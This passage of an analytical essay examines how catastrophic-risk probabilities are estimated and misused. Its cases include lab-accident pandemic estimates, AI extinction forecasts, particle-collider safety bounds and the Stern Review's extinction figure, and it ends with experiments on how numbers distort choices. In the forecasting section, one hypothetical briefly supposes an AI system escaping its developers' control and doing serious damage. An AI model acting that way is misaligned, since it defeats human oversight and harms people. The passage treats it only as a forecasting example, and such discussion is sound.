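They also estimated that such a pandemic would kill between 2 million and 1.4 billion people. The lower figure looks like a slip, because their lowest inputs (24% of 7 billion people infected, 1% of those dying) give about 17 million deaths, which also fits their lowest expected toll of 2,000 deaths per laboratory-year.

In January 2015, Fouchier, in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, started from the same accident records and the same chain. He concluded that his own laboratory, with ten staff, would cause an infection that spread to others far less than once in 33 billion years. That is more than twice the age of the universe, as Daniel Rozell observed in a comparison quoted in *Gain-of-Function Research*. Put on the same footing, as a probability per laboratory-year, the two answers differ by a factor of about 40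 million:

| Input | Lipsitch and Inglesby | Fouchier | Fouchier lower by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infections in the records | 4 in 2,044 laboratory-years | Fewer than 1 in 70,000 person-years, counting viruses only | 14 |
| Sealed cabinets, training, working in pairs | No adjustment | Assumed tenfold reduction | 10 |
| Vaccinated staff | No adjustment | 65% effective | 3 |
| Antiviral drugs after exposure | No adjustment | 80% effective | 5 |
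| Infected worker sheds less virus | No adjustment | Assumed hundredfold reduction | 100 |
| Quarantine | No adjustment | Hundredfold reduction | 100 |
| Virus adapted to ferrets, not humans | No adjustment | Assumed twofold reduction | 2 |
| Risk per laboratory-year | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 400 billion to 1 in 33 billion | About 40 million |

Lipsitch and Inglesby had themselves warned that better containment, vaccines and drugs might make their figures too high, so both sides agreed on the direction of most of these adjustments but disagreed about their size. Fouchier acknowledged that nobody had measured the effect of his laboratory's containment measures and said he assumed "at least a factor of 10". He got the factor for quarantine by comparing the roughly 100 people an adult normally meets in five days with the one or none a quarantined worker would meet.

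Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015), in *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*, called the tenfold factor arbitrary and objected that Fouchier had no data for the effect of quarantine. From clinical studies, they estimated that drugs and vaccination would make an infected worker 5 to 8 times less infectious, rather than 100 times. They added that many workers in the original records had already received vaccines or prompt treatment, so Fouchier had partly counted the same protection twice.

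The absence of viral infections in the records is also weaker evidence of low risk than Fouchier's calculation implies. If an event has not happened in n trials, the 95% upper confidence limit on its probability is about 3/n. For 2,044 laboratory-years without a viral infection, that limit is 0.15%, only slightly below the 0.2% that Lipsitch and Inglesby used. Viral infections have occurred in laboratories in other countries. *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* (2026) lists laboratory-associated outbreaks of SARS in Singapore, Taiwan and Beijing in 2003 and 2004.

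Another weakness is that several of Fouchier's safeguards can fail together. Drugs and quarantine both depend on somebody noticing the exposure. On his figures, they together reduce the risk by a factor of 500 (5 × 100). But if one exposure in ten goes unnoticed, the risk is 0.1 + 0.9/500, or about 10%, of what it would be without them, so they reduce it only about tenfold. Neither measure helps if the infection happens somewhere else. In three recent accidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, staff sent out dangerous material that they thought was harmless or didn't know was contaminated.

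Lipsitch and Inglesby are more persuasive about the size of the adjustments, but their own range may still be inaccurate because they applied an average for many laboratories and pathogens to an unusual kind of experiment. In *Comments on Fouchier's calculation of risk and elapsed time for escape*, Klotz (2015) recalculated the risk as about 3 in 100,000 by multiplying a 0.03% chance that an infection reaches the community by a 10% chance that it then becomes a pandemic. The ranges in the two original papers are far apart, so an official who had seen only one would have had no warning of the other. Each range accounts for uncertainty about some of the inputs but not for the possibility that the author chose the wrong ones.

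The authors also had positions to defend. Fouchier disclosed that he worked in the field and held a related patent. Lipsitch and Inglesby were arguing for a moratorium, and they recommended that people with no personal stake in the outcome direct the official assessment.

### What the official analysis changed

The US government commissioned that assessment from the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, which delivered its risk-benefit analysis in 2016. Gryphon mostly compared altered strains with natural ones, so much of the analysis did not depend on knowing how often accidents happen. It also gave some absolute figures. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) reports them as a 0.002% to 0.1% chance each year that accidents in this kind of research in the United States would cause a global pandemic.

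Gryphon's highest figure is about what ten laboratories would produce at Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest rate. Its lowest is tens of thousands of times Fouchier's estimate for ten laboratories like his. Professional analysts with more time had ruled out the most reassuring answer, but their own range spanned a factor of 50. Millett and Snyder-Beattie doubled Gryphon's figures to allow for deliberate misuse, which Gryphon had judged about as serious as accidents, and multiplied them by four on the assumption that a quarter of the research takes place in the United States. The resulting range for the whole world, 0.016% to 0.8% a year, still spans a factor of 50.

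The government's biosecurity advisers recommended lifting the funding pause once there was a system for reviewing risky proposals, and the health department did so in December 2017, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*. The department defined the pathogens that needed special review as "likely highly transmissible" and "likely highly virulent". It set no maximum probability of a pandemic, so reviewers still had to judge each proposal for themselves. Outsiders could not easily check those judgements. *Proposed Changes to U.S. Policy on Potential Pandemic Pathogen Oversight and Implementation* criticizes the department for approving new experiments without notifying the public, which reporters revealed in January 2019.

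The White House issued a broader policy in May 2024, due to take effect a year later. The day before it took effect, President Trump ordered his science office to revise or replace it within 120 days and told agencies to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in the meantime.

### Probabilities of extinction from AI

Analysts of laboratory accidents can at least count past accidents. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that nobody has a comparable basis for estimating the probability that AI will cause human extinction. They say a forecaster can try to persuade a sceptic to accept an estimate in three ways, and that all three fail for AI extinction risk.

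An inductive estimate needs a reference class of similar past events, and critics of AI risk estimates find no suitable one for AI. A deductive estimate needs a reliable model of how the event would happen. Astronomers have such a model for asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and know how frequency falls as energy rises, so they can estimate how often large ones occur. Data from nuclear tests help them calculate how big an impact would have to be to fill the sky with dust and ruin harvests. Nobody has comparable equations for technological progress or for how governments will respond to it. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power human-level AI would need by comparing it with the brain, but this doesn't show whether people could control such an AI.

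The remaining option is a subjective probability from someone with a record of good judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that such people disagree. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI specialists and superforecasters (people with excellent records on questions about world events) spent months trying to persuade one another. The median AI specialist gave a 3% probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. A quarter of the specialists put it at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures close to zero. Few participants changed their minds, although the organisers paid them for persuading others.

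The institute's survey of the public gives more reason for doubt. Asked for a percentage, college graduates gave a median probability of 5% that humanity would die out by 2100 from any cause, close to the specialists' 6% and above the superforecasters' 1%. The researchers then gave people from the same sample examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, and asked them to complete the phrase "1 in X". According to the passage titotal quotes, the median fell to 1 in 15 million, lower by a factor of 750,000. titotal attributes this to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to whatever number comes to mind first, since percentages suggest numbers between 1 and 100 while odds suggest lotteries. The experiment tested the public, so it doesn't show how much the wording affects specialists. But specialists disagree widely even when they answer the same question. In one set of answers about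 extinction within a few years, AI specialists' estimates ranged from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10.

### What a forecasting record can show

Superforecasters earned their reputation on short-term questions. The Good Judgment Project identified them by asking more than 2,000 people to forecast world events. The best did consistently well on many subjects and beat both specialists and professional intelligence analysts. Even an hour of training noticeably improved people's accuracy. But Beard and colleagues report that the best forecasters did significantly worse on questions more than 12 months ahead, and it is unclear whether anyone could do better over such periods.

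Such a record may also fail to reveal errors about very rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters, F and G, who know the true probability of every event. F always states it. G does too, except that she never goes below 1%, so she gives a one-in-a-million event a 1% chance. An evaluator scores them with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not), or with a logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, F and G disagree about only one event in a hundred, and by at most one percentage point. The difference in their average scores is tiny compared with the chance variation in each score. To be 95% sure of seeing F ahead, the evaluator would need about a hundred million forecasts with the logarithmic score and about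 a trillion with the Brier score.

Narayanan and Kapoor go too far in concluding that such overestimation is "simply empirically undetectable". The evaluator could look separately at G's forecasts of rare events. Suppose G gives a 1% probability to each of 1,000 unrelated events whose true probability is 1 in 10,000. If she were right, about ten would happen, and the chance of none happening would be only about 1 in 23,000. In fact there is about a 90% chance that none will happen, which would give the evaluator good evidence that she exaggerates. A forecaster could build up a useful record this way from questions about dam failures, aircraft accidents and disease outbreaks. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection still holds for extinction from AI, because it would be hard to know whether the forecaster's skill carried over.

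Forecasters have replied that a number is useful even when nobody can check it. Two people who call a risk "negligible" and "serious" may not know how far apart they are, but figures of 0.1% and 10% make the gap clear. Numbers can also help them find out why they disagree. Suppose Ann puts the risk of an AI catastrophe this century at 10% and Ben puts it at 0.1%. Each then estimates the chance of a warning sign, such as an AI system escaping its developers' control and doing serious damage within five years. Ann gives this a 50% chance, and would raise her estimate of catastrophe to 16% if it happened and lower it to 4% if it didn't. Ben gives it a 1% chance, and would raise his estimate to 5% if it happened. Their estimates differ a hundredfold today but would differ only about threefold if the warning sign appeared. Most of their disagreement is therefore about the next five years, after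 which one of them will look like the better forecaster.

People can later judge Ann and Ben on their forecasts of the warning sign, but the 16% and the 5% remain as hard to check as before. A Forecasting Research Institute study that followed the 2022 tournament suggests that such exercises can show participants where they differ, but not who is right. The study traced many of the disagreements about AI to differences in worldview that went well beyond AI.

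Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of nearer and more ordinary events, such as AI's effects on employment, because forecasters can build up a relevant track record on them. They warn that the questions are hard to define well. On the forecasting site Metaculus, over 1,300 people together gave a 96% probability that machines would match human intelligence before 2040. The question defined this as success in graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the forecast but denied that it meant much for policy. They also forecast, without giving a probability, that restrictions on AI development are "likely to increase" existential risk.

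## How are risk numbers misused?

People can misuse even a carefully calculated probability. They may forget that it rests on an argument that could be wrong, treat a maximum as a best guess, reduce a range to a single figure, or use the number for a purpose it doesn't suit. Presenting the number more clearly can prevent some of these mistakes, but others are harder to prevent because the people who make them have a reason to prefer the simpler or more reassuring version.

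### The chance that the argument is wrong

Suppose a safety report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this is only the probability of catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. Its authors cannot fully allow for a mistake they have not noticed. If X means that the catastrophe happens and A that the argument is sound, the probability the reader wants is

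P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Ord and colleagues suppose that the argument behind the report's one-in-a-billion estimate has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed and that, if it is, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe. The possible flaw then adds 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million, to the estimate, which makes the total about a thousand times the report's figure. The same correction would barely change an estimate of 10%. It matters for very small probabilities because almost any alternative to one in a billion is higher.

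An argument can fail because of its theory, its model or its arithmetic. Lord Kelvin put the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years because nobody yet knew about heat from radioactivity. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the theory but left the contribution of lithium-7 out of their model, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the 4 to 8 they predicted. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another was written for metric ones. For a rough error rate, Ord and colleagues cite a statistical model of biomedical research, which implies that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. They acknowledge that physicists may make fewer mistakes.

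They tested their idea on particle colliders, machines that smash particles together at close to the speed of light. The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven National Laboratory, near New York, and the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, near Geneva, have both caused public alarm. Critics feared that a collision might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth, or a "strangelet", a clump of hypothetical matter that would convert the planet into more of itself. One group of physicists had put the strangelet risk at RHIC below 2 in a billion a year, but their argument had about 30 steps. If each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the argument would have about a 0.3% chance of containing one.

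Ord and colleagues worked backwards from an acceptable risk for the LHC. A disaster would have killed the 6.5 billion people then alive. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, in their example, the probability of disaster had to be below about 1 in 6.5 million. Even if the LHC's safety report had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the probability of disaster given a flaw had to be below 0.15%. They thought it "overly bold" to assume a probability that low without further argument, and concluded that the report should not be the last word on the LHC's safety.

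Nobody knows how to estimate the probability of disaster given that a safety argument is flawed. A flaw only returns the reader to whatever she would have believed without the argument, so it does not make disaster likely. In the one flawed collider assessment that Ord and colleagues describe, physicists had treated the Earth's survival of natural particle collisions as evidence of safety. In 2005, when RHIC had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noted that people could never have observed anything else, since they can only live on a planet that has survived. After correcting for this, they put the risk from colliders below 1 in a trillion a year, far lower than the earlier limit. Ord and colleagues therefore give officials good reason to distrust a reported one in a billion, but no reliable figure to use instead.

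An author could help a little by stating that the figure is valid only if the argument is sound. A second argument would help more. If two independent arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, the chance that both fail is one in a million. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano used backup arguments in this way in their 2008 case for the LHC's safety. They argued that any black holes it made would evaporate almost at once. If they didn't, they would probably keep their electric charge, and the Earth has already survived any charged black holes that cosmic rays have made. If that was also wrong, black holes would either grow too slowly to matter or would already have destroyed certain dense stars that astronomers can still see. These arguments share some physics, so the chance that all of them fail is higher than multiplying their separate chances would give.

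### Declaring a maximum safe

Before RHIC opened, two groups of physicists calculated upper bounds on the strangelet risk, meaning levels that it could not exceed if their assumptions were right. Wit Busza and three colleagues wrote a review that Brookhaven used, and Arnon Dar and two colleagues wrote a separate paper. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, compared these bounds with what the physicists had said about them. Kent, himself a theoretical physicist, multiplied each bound by the world's population, then about 6 billion. The table applies his method to the main bound from Dar's group and the weakest from Busza's:

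| Assessment | Upper bound over ten years | Expected deaths at the bound | Physicists' description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dar and colleagues | 1 in 50 million | 120 | "safe and stringent" |
| Busza and colleagues, first version | 1 in 10,000 | 600,000 | "a comfortable margin of error" |
| Busza and colleagues, second version | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 | None |

Dar and colleagues wrote that it would be safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. But their upper bound on the risk was equivalent to 2 in a billion a year. If the risk were that high, RHIC would probably destroy the Earth within that time.

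In a note added in 2015, Kent guessed at how able physicists could have called a 1 in 10,000 risk comfortable. Busza's group had reasoned from the survival of the Moon, which cosmic rays have been striking for 4.5 billion years. On their most cautious assumptions, if RHIC were certain to destroy the Earth, cosmic rays would by now have made about 10,000 dangerous strangelets on the Moon, and it would have had practically no chance of surviving. Its survival therefore rules out a certain disaster. But if RHIC had a 1 in 10,000 chance of destroying the Earth, cosmic rays would have made only about one dangerous strangelet on the Moon, and the Moon would have had a 37% chance of surviving. Its survival is therefore only weak evidence against a 1 in 10,000 risk.

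The figure of 120 deaths comes from an upper bound on RHIC's risk, and physicists did not expect that toll. Kent stresses that the true risk could lie anywhere below the bounds, and that it is exactly zero if current theory is right. Busza's group also found the theoretical arguments convincing without the bounds. Kent objected to the claim that the bounds were reassuring by themselves. He argued that anyone who relies only on a bound should ask whether they would go ahead if they knew the risk was that high. He thought it clear that the US government would not have authorised a collider certain to kill exactly 120 people.

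After Kent criticised them, Busza and colleagues removed the reassuring descriptions and wrote that they were not trying to decide what level of risk was acceptable. But as Kent understood it, the government had authorised RHIC partly on the basis of the first version. Brookhaven's website still directed readers to that version in April 2003.

Clearer wording would have avoided the false reassurance, but somebody would still have had to choose an acceptable limit. Kent looked for one in a British standard for nuclear waste, which he took to rule out a risk above 1 in a million a year of killing about five people. Applied consistently to the whole world population, the standard would rule out any collider with more than about a 1 in 10¹⁵ annual chance of destroying the Earth. This limit is far stricter than any of the bounds, and it doesn't account for future generations. Kent partly accepted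 the criticism that it also ignores the benefits of the research, but he replied that anyone arguing from the benefits would have to admit that the risk might not be negligible, and nobody had made that argument for RHIC.

Kent wanted society to agree on risk limits well before anyone proposed a particular experiment, with advice from experts who had no stake in it. The first atomic bomb test, during the Second World War, shows what can happen otherwise. Arthur Compton, a leader of the American bomb project, reportedly said he would have stopped the test if the chance of global catastrophe had been more than three in a million, and that the calculated risk was slightly lower. The scientists' analysis of whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere contained no such probability. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the question, suggested that Compton had made the figure up "off the top of his head".

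### How CERN stopped giving probabilities

According to Johnson (2017), in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, particle physicists took a different lesson from RHIC and learned to keep probabilities out of the debate about the LHC. When the theorist John Ellis gave a talk at CERN on the collider's safety in 2008, an audience member remarked that he had "very wisely" not said the word "probability", and Ellis replied, "Absolutely." The year before, CERN's chief scientific officer had told *The New Yorker* that officials were instructed to call the probability zero rather than very small.

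Ellis also described how he responded when the astronomer Martin Rees put the LHC's risk at no more than 1 in 50 million. Ellis contacted Rees and obtained a statement that Rees had never made an estimate and did not believe there was any risk. The figure matches the bound that Dar's group had calculated for RHIC, a different machine, so Rees may have borrowed it.

CERN had no number to repeat, and its assurances became stronger as they passed from one document to the next, although the later statements added nothing new about black holes. Giddings and Mangano concluded that there was "no risk of any significance whatsoever". CERN's safety group relied on their paper but wrote of "no conceivable danger". CERN's scientific policy committee then called the group's report "proof".

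The physicists had understandable reasons for avoiding numbers. Johnson accepts that the public may mistake an upper bound for the actual probability, and that critics can make even a tiny probability of destroying the Earth sound intolerable. A physicist who believes that established theory rules out the disaster may also honestly say the risk is zero. But by giving no probability, CERN avoided having to say how large a risk of destroying the planet it would accept, and made it harder for outsiders to see how much the safety case depended on theory that might change.

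That case had already changed several times. In 1999 physicists said that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. Two years later, two teams of theorists showed that under certain assumptions the LHC could. In 2003 a CERN group argued that any black holes would evaporate, but a pioneer of the theory of evaporation questioned this the following year. CERN commissioned new work, which led to the 2008 paper. All five members of the safety group that relied on that paper worked in CERN's theory division, and one of them, Mangano, had co-written the paper. Ellis later called the conclusion of the safety reviews "foregone".

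Johnson wants courts to be able to review experiments like the LHC, and he reads the physicists' remarks with that aim in mind. He doesn't claim that the LHC was dangerous. Changing an argument when new work undermines it is also normal in science. The LHC has run without disaster, but that is weak evidence about who was right, since it would almost certainly have done so even with a 1 in 1,000 risk.

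In a talk at Oxford, Mangano mentioned a probability of less than 1 in 10⁴⁰. Johnson discusses it as if it were the chance of a disaster, but according to his own footnote, it was the chance that a particular star would have survived if the laws of physics allowed the LHC to make dangerous black holes. The number therefore depends on Mangano being right about how black holes would affect the star. CERN could have published it with that explanation and a judgement of how likely Mangano was to be wrong. Readers could then have argued about that judgement instead of the word "zero".

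### Ranges cut down to one number

Rowe and Beard report that policymakers and journalists often convert a range into a single prediction by taking the middle or one of the ends. One reason is that an expected cost is difficult to calculate from a range. With a wide range, the choice of figure can determine the answer. The published range for accidental nuclear war between the United States and Russia, 0.001% to 7% a year, gives these results:

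| Figure taken from the range | Annual probability | Chance of war within 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Lower end | 0.001% | 0.03% |
| Geometric midpoint (equally many times above the lower end and below the upper) | 0.08% | 2.5% |
| Ordinary midpoint | 3.5% | 66% |
| Upper end | 7% | 89% |

A newspaper could print any of these and cite the same research.

Researchers sometimes replace their own ranges with a single number. In 2008 Martin Hellman calculated that the risk of nuclear war from a crisis like the Cuban Missile Crisis was between 0.02% and 0.5% a year, or about 2% to 39% over a century. In 2011 he gave a single figure of 10% a century. Rowe and Beard think he was trying to help people agree on the need for action. They describe the figure as a lower bound, although it is about five times the bottom of his earlier range. It may still be a lower bound on the total risk, because his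 calculation covered only one way a nuclear war could start.

Other readers see a wide range, conclude that nobody knows anything, and ignore the risk. Rowe and Beard consider this a mistake, because an upper end of 7% a year is itself a reason to pay attention. They add that a wide range can be based on plenty of evidence. When they wrote in 2018, climate scientists had spent a century trying to narrow their estimates of the warming caused by carbon dioxide, and still could not rule out more than 6 degrees. But an official cannot give priority to every risk with a high upper end, since an analyst who knew nothing could offer a range of 0 to 100%. The official also needs to know whether there is evidence for the high values or only a lack of evidence against them.

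The economist Charles Manski criticised the same habit in ordinary policy analysis. His *Policy Analysis with Incredible Certitude* (2011) objects to exact predictions that depend on assumptions few people have reason to believe. The Congressional Budget Office, for example, gives Congress a single figure for a bill's effect on the federal deficit over ten years. In March 2010 it predicted that President Obama's health care reform would reduce deficits by $138 billion, and gave no range. Manski called this "conventional certitude", meaning a prediction that people generally accept as accurate although it may not be. He used "dueling certitudes" for studies that reach contradictory conclusions, each presented as certain. Fouchier's calculation of laboratory risk and Lipsitch and Inglesby's come close to this, although both gave ranges.

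Manski also repeated a story, possibly invented, about an economist who offered President Lyndon Johnson a range for a forecast. Johnson supposedly replied, "Ranges are for cattle. Give me a number." If officials are this impatient with ranges, publishing better ones will not be enough.

Rowe and Beard recommend adding a statement of confidence, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does when it calls a finding "likely (medium confidence)". This shows readers how good the evidence is, but a budget office calculating expected losses will still want one figure. The right figure for that is the mean, which can be very different from the most likely value. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 90% chance that an annual risk is 0.01% and a 10% chance that it is 5%. The mean is about 0.5%, fifty times the more likely value. If she publishes the mean beside the range and explains how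 she got it, the budget office will not have to pick a number itself.

### The Stern Review's extinction figure

Nicholas Stern's 2006 review of the economics of climate change put the probability of human extinction at 0.1% a year to set a discount rate. A rough figure was good enough for this, because even a probability ten times lower would not greatly change the case for cutting emissions. Welfare a century from now would count for 99% as much as the same welfare today, instead of about 90%. The figure has stranger implications when read as a forecast, since humanity would have only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving another 10,000 years if the risk stayed at 0.1% a year.

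*Car Crashes and Mass Extinction Events* (2016), by the risk communication consultant Peter Sandman, traces how the Stern Review's figure of a 0.1% annual chance of extinction became a news story. The Global Priorities Project, a group concerned with catastrophic risks, wrote in a report that the Review had "suggested" this figure. On a page designed to attract attention, the group then called it an "estimate" and wrote that, if it was correct, the average person was over five times likelier to die in an extinction event than in a car crash. *The Atlantic* built an article around the comparison in April 2016. After a critic on Tumblr pointed out that Stern had only assumed the figure, the Global Priorities Project published a correction and got *The Atlantic* to change its text.

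By then other writers had repeated the story. Geier's *Don't Worry About Car Crashes, You're Just Going to Die* (2016), in *Fortune*, presented the 0.1% figure as the Stern Review's actual estimate. The comparison with car crashes is far more sensitive to error in that figure than Stern's discount rate is. About 1 in 9,395 Americans dies in a car crash each year, so an annual extinction risk of 0.1% is about nine times as high. If the true risk were ten times lower, death in a car crash would be slightly more likely than extinction.

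Figures can also change as people copy them. Geier converted a 1 in 120 lifetime chance of dying in a crash into 1.2%, when it is about 0.8%. *Car Crashes and Mass Extinction Events* points out that *The Atlantic*'s correction gave Stern's figure as ".01", which is ten times too high. Ord and colleagues wrote that 11% of statistical results in two leading journals had errors, but Johnson cited them as saying that one in ten articles did.

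Sandman describes a similar mistake about pandemic influenza. In 2004 an economist at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention entered assumptions into a computer model, which produced a figure of 2 to 7.4 million deaths. The media widely reported this as the agency's prediction of deaths from a bird flu pandemic.

Rowe and Beard recommend stating a figure's purpose, which might have helped here, but only if the people who reused the figure had copied the statement too. The comparison made headlines even though the Global Priorities Project had included the caveat "if this estimate is correct" and had acknowledged elsewhere in its report that nobody could estimate the annual risk of extinction robustly. Sandman thought the group's main argument did not need the number, since people already take precautions against car crashes while knowing that a crash is unlikely. But the comparison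 brought the report a national audience, which gives other authors a reason to print similar ones.

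## Does quantification push other values aside?

Even an accurate, well-understood probability could lead to worse decisions if it draws officials away from unquantified considerations. Critics of quantification argue that people give more weight to what is measured, that putting different values on one scale changes what those values mean, and that people gradually adopt the measure as their goal. The best experiments bear only on the first of these claims.

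### Why a number might get too much weight

The classic statement of this worry, the law professor Laurence Tribe's *Trial by Mathematics* (1971), came from a dispute about criminal trials. In 1968 the Supreme Court of California overturned a robbery conviction because the prosecutor had multiplied guessed frequencies for features such as a yellow car and a moustache. He told the jury that a randomly chosen couple had only a 1 in 12 million chance of fitting the description. Two years later, Michael Finkelstein and William Fairley proposed that jurors should learn to use Bayes' theorem to handle statistical evidence properly, and Tribe argued against them.

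Finkelstein and Fairley had imagined a man accused of stabbing his girlfriend. A palm print on the knife matches his, and only one person in a thousand has a print like it. By their method, a juror who previously thought him 25% likely to be guilty should now think him 99.7% likely. Tribe objected that the man might have handled the knife on another occasion, or that somebody might have planted it. If there is a 10% chance that his print would be on the knife even if he were innocent, the probability of guilt falls to 77%. But the 10% would be a guess, whereas an expert would testify to the one in a thousand, and Tribe expected jurors to concentrate on the expert's figure. He called this the dwarfing of soft variables and attributed it to the "overbearing impressiveness" of numbers, a phrase that LLRX's *Calculating Justice* (2013) repeats.

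Tribe also raised an objection that better mathematics would not resolve. A juror who calculates a probability of guilt has to decide how high it must be to convict, and so openly accept that some of the people she convicts will be innocent. He thought this conflicted so seriously with other values in a trial that courts should generally avoid such methods even if they made verdicts more accurate. The physicists at CERN were in a similar position when they declined to say how large a risk of destroying the planet they would accept.

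### The experiments on "quantification fixation"

Tribe was predicting how jurors would behave. Half a century later, Chang, Kirgios and colleagues (2024), in *Does counting change what counts?*, tested the general idea in 21 experiments with more than 23,000 people. In one, 1,000 people chose between two hotels. Hotel Luxe cost $400 a night and was rated 5, while Hotel Milton cost $100 and was rated 3. Half the participants saw the ratings as numbers and the prices as rows of cash symbols, and the other half saw the prices as numbers and the ratings as rows of stars. Participants chose Luxe 51.6% of the time when the ratings were numbers and 33.0% of the time when the prices were numbers.

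The team found the same pattern in many other choices, some of which appear in the main paper and some in the *Supplementary Materials for “Does counting change what counts?”* The table shows how many people chose one of the two options, depending on whether they saw a number for its stronger attribute or for its weaker one:

| Choice | Participants | Option | Number for its stronger attribute | Number for its weaker attribute |
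|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer intern | 1,000 | Better at management, worse at calculus | 83.8% | 68.9% |
| Conference site | 1,000 | Better connected, less sustainable | 78.0% | 60.8% |
| Worker to hire, with a bonus at stake | 1,000 | Better at maths, worse at judging angles | 66.5% | 54.5% |
| Used car | 1,000 | Better condition, less safe | 62.8% | 23.6% |
| City park project | 1,000 | More benefit, less efficient | 85.6% | 58.0% |
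| Charity for a real $1 donation, in person | 701 | Better finances, worse culture | 56.7% | 41.4% |
| The same charities, US national sample | 602 | Better finances, worse culture | 56.0% | 25.9% |
| The same charities, vote by social media users | 236 | Better finances, worse culture | 48.3% | 35.6% |

The social media users did not know they were in an experiment. The team had hoped for 1,000 of them but got only 236, so the difference could more easily be due to chance (p = 0.065). In the hiring task, people who saw numbers for the less useful skill earned 6% less than the others.

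These comparisons do not show which group's preferences were distorted. To find out, the team asked 2,000 people which of two software engineers to promote. One was more likely to advance in the company, and the other more likely to stay. When participants saw both likelihoods in words, 32.7% chose the engineer more likely to advance. When they saw both in numbers, 27.9% did, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the share rose to 44.2% when only the likelihood of advancing was a number, and fell to 21.8% when only the likelihood of staying was. All the participants had a key to the words ("almost certain" meant 95%), so the distortion came from mixing the formats, not from a lack of information.

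Chang and colleagues think the main cause is that people find numbers easier to compare. In another version of the park experiment, they replaced round scores such as 75/100 with awkward equivalents such as 51/68. People were 9 percentage points more likely to choose the park with the greater benefit when benefit was the numerical attribute and the scores were round, but 6 points less likely when the scores were awkward. But when the team repeated this with different scores, the awkward fractions only reduced the effect from 34 points to 25.

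In the national sample, the gap was also wider among people who felt more comfortable with numbers, by about 10 percentage points for each extra point on a six-point scale. Their scores on a test of numerical ability made no detectable difference. If this carries over to government, analysts who like working with numbers may be especially prone to the effect.

The team also tested several other explanations. People did not seem to treat a number as a sign of importance. After seeing how the information about restaurants would be presented, 72.4% said cost mattered more than travel time when cost would be shown as a number, and 76.4% said the same when travel time would be. Most people also judged correctly that a gap between two bars was as large as the equivalent gap between two numbers. The effect was just as strong when the numbers were ranges, such as $25 to $45 for a meal. If researchers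 give officials a range for the probability of a catastrophe, the uncertainty may be clearer, but officials will probably still give the number too much weight.

### Do officials behave this way?

All 21 experiments come from one team, and none tested officials. In the experiment closest to policymaking, members of the public imagined voting on how to spend part of a city's budget, and each made one quick choice between two options with two attributes apiece. But an agency takes months over a regulation, and lawyers, scientists and affected industries have a chance to point out what the analysis omits. Agencies can also make the effect worse, for instance by putting monetised impacts in a summary table and the rest in an appendix. The experiments don't show which of these influences is stronger.

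Studies suggest that policymakers don't always give numbers too much weight. In an experiment, Mattie Toma and Elizabeth Bell (2024) found that the value US government officials placed on a programme depended only weakly on how much it achieved. Policymakers Lab's *Numbers Tell, Words Sell* summarises a 2025 study in which 145 academic social scientists described the effects of real policies to 66 policymakers. The academics chose words over numbers 12.5% of the time when their goal was accuracy, and 41% of the time when it was to persuade the policymakers that an effect was large. The effects they conveyed in words were 49% larger, and the policymakers believed them. This does not contradict Chang and colleagues, who kept the information the same in both formats, but it does mean that an official who asks for words instead of numbers may get a more slanted account.

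The experiments are therefore strong evidence about how individuals choose between options described partly in numbers and partly in words. They give some reason to expect an official reading a briefing alone to choose in a similar way, but they are not evidence that quantification pushes aside other values in government policy. Robinson observed that US agencies issued major regulations without quantifying any benefits, which suggests that other considerations often prevail in government policy.

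Even if officials share the bias, it is not always a reason to withhold a probability. When an agency considers a protective measure, it usually knows the cost in dollars. If it describes the catastrophe only in words, the bias would favour saving the money. A probability would help balance the comparison, although it might still overshadow whatever remained in words, such as the fact that the people at risk had no say. Chicago Booth's *To Sway Someone's Decision, Use Numbers* recommends that advisers who can't quantify something emphasise how large it is. The promotion experiment suggests a stronger remedy, putting numbers on everything, but people object to having some of their values quantified.

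### Putting different values on one scale

The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Mitchell Stevens (1998) use the term "commensuration" for comparing different things by a common measure. They argue that it turns differences of kind into differences of amount, so that the things compared can seem interchangeable. For some people, valuing a thing partly means refusing to make such a comparison. For example, a parent who named any price for a child would have misunderstood the relationship.

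Espeland's main case is the Orme Dam, which the US Bureau of Reclamation planned to build near Phoenix, Arizona. It would have flooded much of the Fort McDowell reservation, where a Yavapai community lived. They refused to sell the land at any price because they saw it as part of who they were. The Bureau's analysts wanted to take the community's losses seriously, so they included them as social effects to weigh against flood control and water supply. The analysts recorded how badly the dam would hurt the Yavapai, but they treated the harm as something that large enough benefits could outweigh, which the Yavapai denied.

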